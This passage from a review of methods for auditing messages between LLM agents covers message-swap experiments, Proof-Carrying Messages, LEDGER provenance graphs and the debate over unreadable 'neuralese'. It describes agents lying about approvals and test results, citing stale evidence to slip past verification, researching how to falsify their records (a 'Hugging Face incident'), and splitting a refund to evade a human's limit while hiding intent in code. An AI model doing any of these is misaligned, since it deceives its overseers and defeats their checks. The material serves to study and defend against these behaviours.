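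The receiver's instructions also affect both rates. The results above come from a prompt that asked the receiver to evaluate its own reasoning and the message critically. Li and colleagues also tried a stricter procedure, in which the receiver checks each claim in the message, then each claim in its own reasoning, against the problem and answers using the claims that pass. With full reasoning as the message, correction fell from 80% to 57% and preservation rose from 42% to 67%.

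The stricter procedure also changed the ranking of the channels. StateBridge's selectivity fell from 63% to 56%, and it went from the best of the three richer channels to the worst, while LatentMAS's selectivity rose from 51% to 61%. A channel's score therefore applies only to the instructions used in the test. The kind of instruction may also matter, since Gong and colleagues found that simply telling receivers to prioritise their evidence didn't stop messages from overriding right answers.

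### Separating specific content from the presence of a message

Zhang and Emu also audited LatentMAS, using four message settings:

- no message;
- the sender's message about the current question;
- the sender's message about another question, of similar length;
- a message about the current question that the receiver generates itself, with the same amount of computation.

They calculate five measures from these. The first three have the same names as measures that Lowe and colleagues used, with formulas adapted to latent messages.

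| Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Positive signalling | Whether the message reveals if the sender's own answer was right |
| Positive listening | How far the receiver's predictions differ between the current message and none |
| Causal influence of communication | How far its predictions differ between the current message and another question's |
| Content-attributable gain | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with another question's |
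| Self-substitution gap | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with the receiver's own |

If $U$ is accuracy, the total effect of adding a message splits exactly into two parts:

$$U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{current}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

The first part is the effect of having a message about some other question, and the second is the content-attributable gain. The table gives both in percentage points:

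| Test | Model | Total effect | Presence of a message | Specific content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Qwen3-4B | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | Qwen3-8B | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Qwen3-4B | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH-500) | Qwen3-8B | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | Qwen3-4B | −0.6 | −3.0 | +2.3 |
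| School science (ARC-Challenge) | Qwen3-8B | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.6 |

On MATH-500, the smaller model kept more than half of its gain and the larger model kept about four-fifths when the message was about a different problem. On GSM8K, the smaller model's total of −1 is the sum of two larger effects in opposite directions.

The samples are small, especially for MATH-500, where the larger model's 10-point gain is four problems out of 40. Cheng and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on GSM8K with 2,500 answers per condition, and found that specific content raised the smaller model's score by 1.5 points and didn't raise the larger model's. The 5.2 points in the table are therefore probably an overestimate, though the two audits didn't use identical settings.

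A large self-substitution gap is also easy to mistake for evidence that the second agent's work on the problem helped a lot. On MATH-500, the gap for the larger model was 10 points, but so was the total effect, which means the receiver's own message helped no more than having no message. The other agent's message about an unrelated problem added about 8 points, so most of what the second agent added can't have come from its work on the problem at hand.

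### Where communication fails

A receiver might give a wrong answer because the message format left out something essential, the sender chose the wrong facts, or the receiver misused the right ones. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, call the corresponding requirements sufficiency, selection and utilisation. They generated test cases from known probabilities, so they could use Bayes' rule to calculate the best possible prediction from any set of facts.

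In their example for sufficiency, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one was delivered. If the two types are equally likely, each agent will correctly report a 50% chance of a match, whichever type it has seen. Even together, the two reports give no information about whether the connectors match, although exchanging the connector types would settle it.

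To measure this loss in general, let $Y$ be the outcome, $S$ the information everyone shares, $U$ all the agents' private evidence, and $P^*$ their exact probability reports. The loss from sending the reports in place of the evidence is

$$\Delta_P = H(Y \mid S, P^*) - H(Y \mid S, U)$$

In the connector example, the first term is one bit and the second is zero. In a harder version with capacity and temperature requirements, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, so the errors came from the format.

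To test selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent a manual with 16 or 64 entries and another agent the error code to look up. With messages limited to 64 tokens, the agents got 74 of 100 answers right when the first sent as many entries as would fit, and all 100 right when the second asked for the entry first. Asking first no longer helped when Chu and Shen encoded the manual compactly enough to send it whole.

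The test of utilisation used a compactly encoded manual of 1,024 entries. Qwen3.5-27B answered 22 of 25 questions correctly when it received the full manual, and all 25 when it first requested the relevant entry. When allowed more reasoning, it also answered all 25 correctly from the full manual, so the manual did contain the information it needed.

Inspecting the messages also showed that the smaller Qwen model sometimes failed to send its question, so the agent making the final decision had entries from the manual but didn't know which one mattered. All 18 of the model's errors in the two formats where agents took turns came from such cases. In 17 of them, the deciding agent gave its answer a probability of 0 or 1 even though it was missing a necessary context feature.

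### When the replacement doesn't fit the context

These audits show which outcomes a message affects, but not what it means. If replacing the signal "k" makes a receiver switch from a red triangle to a blue circle, "k" could have meant "red", "triangle" or "the one on the left". Gazzaev and colleagues therefore describe their results as evidence that the agents communicate, and don't claim to have found a language that people could read.

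Context-dependent messages also make interventions harder to interpret. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain that replacing a value inside a single model deletes the original information but can also "spoof" the model by inserting information that is false or conflicts with everything else. In one test, they compared replacements taken from other inputs with a constant chosen to do the least damage. For the median component, the constant caused only 18% as much loss, so most of the component's apparent importance under the other replacements came from spoofing. The proportion may be quite different for messages between agents, but the receivers that followed another case's cache were spoofed in the same way.

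Suppose an agent offers three flights and its partner replies "the second one". If the auditor substitutes "the fifth one" from another conversation, the reply refers to nothing, and the agent may fail in a way it wouldn't have with no reply. If the substitute is "the third one", the agent will book the wrong flight without any sign of a problem. The agent could at least recognise that a more explicit substitute, such as "the 9:40 to Oslo", belongs to a different trip. An audit could find a larger effect for the vaguer message because the receiver can't tell that the substitute is wrong.

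Swapping can also make a message seem less important than it is. If the partner replies "the usual one" in nine conversations out of ten, a random swap will leave the words unchanged at least 81% of the time, even if the usual flight differs between conversations. The measured effect of the message's specific content will therefore be small, and an auditor might conclude that the partner has hardly any influence over which flight the agent books.

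A better replacement is the message the same sender would have sent in the same situation if one relevant fact had been different. Gazzaev and colleagues came close to this by changing the sender's fact and leaving the receiver's context unchanged. Editing the text by hand is less reliable. When Gong and colleagues reversed a message's conclusion and adjusted the reasoning to match, accuracy moved in the expected direction in all 11 combinations of model and test. When they changed only the final answer and one sentence, the effect was significant in four of nine, perhaps because the new conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it.

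Rerunning the sender with one fact changed avoids such contradictions and also works for latent messages. For the flight booking, the auditor would keep the three flights and the earlier conversation the same, change the partner's preferred departure time, and let the partner reply again. The auditor can do this only with a record of the information the partner had when it wrote the original reply.

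## Audits that read messages against records of what agents knew and did

Altering a message shows whether the receiver relies on it. To find out what the message meant, an auditor usually has to reconstruct the context in which the agent wrote it. Suppose a customer-service agent tells a payments agent, "Alice approved refunds for this order." Somebody reading this later needs to know what the sender could see, what the agents had said earlier, what their words meant at the time, and what they did next. Any of these can be missing, out of date or false:

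| What the auditor needs | Missing | Out of date | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sender could see | "This order" could be any order | The order has changed since, so a sensible request looks careless | An invented request looks like an honest mistake |
| Earlier exchanges | "This" refers back to nothing | The log stops before a correction ("sorry, order 18") | A planted message points to the wrong order |
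| Vocabulary in force | The auditor assumes that "approved" has its everyday meaning | "Approved" used to mean a person's decision and now means an automatic check | A planted definition makes a check look like a person's decision |
| Actions that followed | Nobody can tell whether the receiver took the message as permission | The record shows a refund but not its reversal | The receiver reports a refund that it never made |

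Missing context often does less harm than outdated or false context, because the auditor can see that something is missing. An auditor who finds outdated or false context may accept it and stop looking. Missing definitions are an exception, because the auditor may not realize that a familiar word has a special meaning. Auditors also need to know when each definition applied. If somebody tightened the test behind the result code CLEAN_NULL last week, the code stands for weaker evidence in messages sent before the change.

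An auditor needs one record of what the agent saw, including any errors, and another of what was true. Suppose a customer complained about order 18, but the agent's screen showed order 81 by mistake. An auditor who assumes the agent's message refers to order 18 will misread it, because the agent meant 81.

### Which record settles "this order"

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) works through a very similar message, in which one agent asks another to refund $120 on order 81 and adds that "alice approved refunds up to $200 for this order". PCM stands for Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol in which agents attach evidence to claims like this one.

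The evidence comes from a separate service, called the signer, which the agents can't control. It handles requests for permission and keeps a log that the agents can't write to. Four items matter here:

1. a decision record, which shows that the agent asked for permission to request refunds and that a person had to answer;
2. an approval request, which the signer created for that decision;
3. an approval record, which shows that Alice answered yes to that request;
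4. a grant, which the signer issued because of that approval, and which lets the agent request refunds for one hour if the order is 81 and the amount is at most $200.

The grant shows what "this order" refers to, and the approval record shows whether Alice approved anything, but neither is enough alone. The approval record identifies the agent's call by a name the agent chose, so an agent could ask to read a file, name that call "refund-81-approved", and get Alice to approve it. An early draft of PCM would have accepted this as proof. In the current version, identifiers link the four items and show that Alice's answer produced this grant.

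The receiver's software then compares the order number in the refund request with the one in the grant. It doesn't have to interpret "this order" because the protocol makes the sender put the order number, 81, in its own field, which in effect decontextualizes the claim. Messages can also contain free text, which the signature covers, but none of the checks address its meaning.

The records still don't settle whether "up to $200" means $200 per refund or $200 in total. The grant's conditions apply to each request separately, and the rules that Ghosh lists don't add up earlier refunds. An agent could therefore send two requests for $120 within the hour, and both would pass. If Alice meant $200 in total, the log would correctly show that she approved the grant's terms, but not that she had misunderstood them.

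### Evidence the agent cannot write

Each record in the log has a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the record changes. The signer combines these hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash represents the whole log, and signs that hash. To prove that a record belongs to a log of $n$ records, the sender supplies up to $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ other hashes, and the receiver uses them to recompute the signed one. The example log has nine records, so four hashes are enough, and a log of a million records would need 20. An agent that alters or invents a record can't find hashes that lead to the signed result.

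A genuine record is still weak evidence if the agent supplied its content. PCM therefore distinguishes results that the agent reported from results that another party recorded, such as a gateway that ran the tool itself. A claim is proven only if a record from another party establishes it. It is unproven if there is no evidence or only the agent's word, and it fails if the evidence doesn't check out or doesn't support the claim. Ghosh's demonstration shows how this affects the refund:

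| Message | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The original request | Accepted |
| Adds that the refund tests passed, without evidence | Accepted, with that claim marked unproven |
| Changes the hash of one record | Rejected |
| Asks for $500 | Rejected, because the grant stops at $200 |

Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages from runs in which agents actually ran test suites, fetched web pages, wrote files and asked for approvals. The messages included 712 lies of 16 kinds. For comparison, Ghosh built models of existing protocols from their specifications. These protocols included A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's standard for messages between agents.

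| What the receiver checks | Lies accepted |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain A2A) | 712 |
| The sender's signature, and whether the message is a repeat (RFC 9421) | 682 |
| Whether the cited records are in a trusted log (SCITT) | 550 |
| Signed authorisations for payments (AP2) | 504 |
| All of the last three | 365 |
| PCM | 10 |

Checking signatures catches few lies because a lying agent can sign its own lie. Checking the log catches more, but a genuine record may be about something else, such as Alice's approval of a different order. PCM had a similar weakness because it used to report what Alice had approved and leave receivers to compare that with the request. A receiver that looked only at the overall verdict accepted a $5 approval for a $50 refund. The protocol now makes the comparison.

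All ten lies that got through relied on out-of-date evidence. In five, a test suite passed, the code changed and the suite then failed, but the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the agent had since overwritten the file it cited. The sender chooses which records to show, so it can leave out later ones. Ghosh has designed a fix that would make the sender include every record since the cited event. Approvals have the same problem, because PCM has no way to revoke a grant. If Alice changes her mind, the grant stays valid until it expires, which can take up to 24 hours.

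Ghosh aimed for PCM to accept no lies and prove at least 99% of honest claims, but it missed both targets. It proved 76 of 78 honest claims (97.4%). In the other two, the agent had reached a website that returned a "not found" page, and the log recorded this as a failed call. Ghosh also designed the lies, so the 1.4% rate applies to those 16 kinds and may not hold for lies that other people invent. The scheme also depends on an honest signer, since a corrupt one could fabricate any record.

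PCM can check only four types of claim: that a test suite passed, that a person approved something, that the agent reached a host, and that it wrote a file. It can't check whether a result called a "clean null" really was one. A draft extension would log that one model had passed its cache to another, along with a fingerprint of the numbers in the cache, but Ghosh acknowledges that this wouldn't prove what those numbers mean.

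### Following a claim back through a session

Most of what agents report doesn't fit those four types. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026), in *LEDGER*, describe a system that records a whole session and helps a reviewer trace any conclusion back to the work behind it. It organises the session in three layers:

- **Trace Records** are the messages, tool calls and outputs, which ordinary software extracts from the transcript by fixed rules.
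- **Evidence Nodes** group records that belong together, such as a command and its output. Files, tables and plots get nodes of their own.
- **Workflow Nodes** group the evidence into phases, such as inspecting data, checking results or making a claim.

Labelled links connect the nodes. For example, a script "produces" a table, the table "supports" a claim, and a change to the code is "checked by" a test. A reviewer can start from the final claim, follow the links back to the table and the script, and open the original records.

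Kim and colleagues tried this on two sessions with a coding agent. In one, the agent added a path-finding function to NetworkX, an established software library. The first version passed its tests. The agent then checked how similar functions handle missing nodes, added a safeguard and a new test, and ran the tests again. Its final message reported one passing run but not what the tests covered. The graph showed that the first run had tested the main behaviour and that the new test covered the safeguard.

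In the other session, the agent analysed air-quality data. Its first script crashed because an optional software package was missing. The graph linked the crash to the repair, the successful rerun and the checks on the finished tables and plot, so a reviewer could see how the agent reached the daily pattern it reported.

Kim and colleagues' evaluation consists only of these examples. They didn't measure how often the links were right, or whether reviewers found more errors or worked faster than with an ordinary log. A language model builds everything above the Trace Records, and if it wrongly links a table to a claim as support, a reviewer who trusts the graph will make the same mistake. Kim and colleagues therefore call the graph an aid to auditing and keep the original records available.

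LEDGER describes no protection against an agent that edits the records it relies on. This is a serious gap because agents in the Hugging Face incident researched how to falsify their records. PCM's log could protect the records, and LEDGER's graph could help people find the relevant ones, but neither paper tests the combination. Each of LEDGER's two sessions also had only one working agent, so they don't show how well the graph would handle shorthand between agents.

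### What current standards carry

An auditor's access to this context depends partly on the standards that agents use to communicate. In an April 2026 review, Yuan and colleagues scored 18 standards based on their specifications. Thirteen explicitly define how messages travel, but only eight explicitly support keeping a shared context. Fewer still support clarifying a misunderstanding, and A2A, Agora and PXP do so most clearly.

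MCP (Model Context Protocol), Anthropic's standard for connecting models to tools, has little or no support for clarification, shared context or verification. An agent can use it to find out that a tool called "book_flight" exists and what format its inputs take, but MCP can't ensure that the agent's understanding of a booking matches what the tool does. An agent might tell a traveller that a flight is booked when the tool has only reserved a seat until midnight.

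Developers fill these gaps with prompts, adapters and other custom software. Yuan and colleagues are mainly concerned that this makes systems harder to maintain and connect. It also creates work for auditors, because the definition they need to interpret a message may be in a prompt or an adapter that the message log doesn't include. When agents instead ask each other for clarification, their questions and answers add some of the missing context to the log.

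Asking for clarification can't establish that the answer is true, though. If the payments agent had asked which order Alice approved, a dishonest sender could have lied again. A2A is one of the better standards for clarification and shared context, yet Ghosh's receiver accepted every lie when it relied on A2A alone.

### Do people have to understand the messages?

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) argues for keeping powerful AI under human control. According to Baronchelli, Microsoft thinks advanced agents should get more freedom to do research and development only if people can monitor them. The report quotes the company's draft code of conduct: "if humans can't understand it, humans can't oversee it." Microsoft released the draft in September to guide its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). *What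 to know about neuralese, the secret language only AI understands* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the code would prohibit those models from reasoning or communicating in "neuralese". Microsoft uses the word broadly, for any AI reasoning or communication that people can't see or can't understand.

The line from the code is too strong if taken literally. The payments agent's software can refuse a $500 refund even if nobody understands the agents' messages. Understanding isn't sufficient either, since agents can lie in plain English. Microsoft partly accepts this, because its report also calls for controls outside the model and independently verifiable records. The line is more convincing for open-ended work such as AI research, where nobody can list in advance everything an agent mustn't do. It is less clear how urgent the problem is. Scribner notes that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned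 about agents communicating in neuralese but didn't specify which agents do so or how widespread it is.

Baronchelli argues that readable words need attention too, because agents can give them local meanings. An overseer should therefore read agents' words alongside their actions to learn how they use those words. This works best in hindsight, because an auditor learns what VETO does by watching agents obey or ignore it, and the first of those actions may have been the one that mattered. The same action can also fit several meanings. An agent that stops work after receiving HOLD may have obeyed the message or may have finished its work. Replaying the situation without the message could distinguish between these explanations, but only if somebody has kept enough of the context to replay it.

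Others may prefer to let agents use whatever code works best and check the results. Scribner cites a July 2026 study in which experimental agents that communicated without words finished tasks four times faster than agents that used text. They also generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens and were up to 14.6% more accurate. If a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, it matters little whether the agents that found it discussed it in English.

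However, a check covers only the effects that somebody specified. The two $120 refunds would pass every check in PCM, even if the agent had split a $240 refund to get around Alice's limit. A readable message such as "send it in two halves so it stays under 200" would reveal the plan, but if the same message were in an unreadable code, the auditor would see two valid refunds and no evidence of intent. Compact codes are therefore easier to justify for proofs than for agents with broad permission to spend money. Where brevity matters, agents could use a code with written rules, like the symbolic languages that Pei and colleagues developed. An auditor could then look up what the messages meant, as long as the agents had followed the rules.
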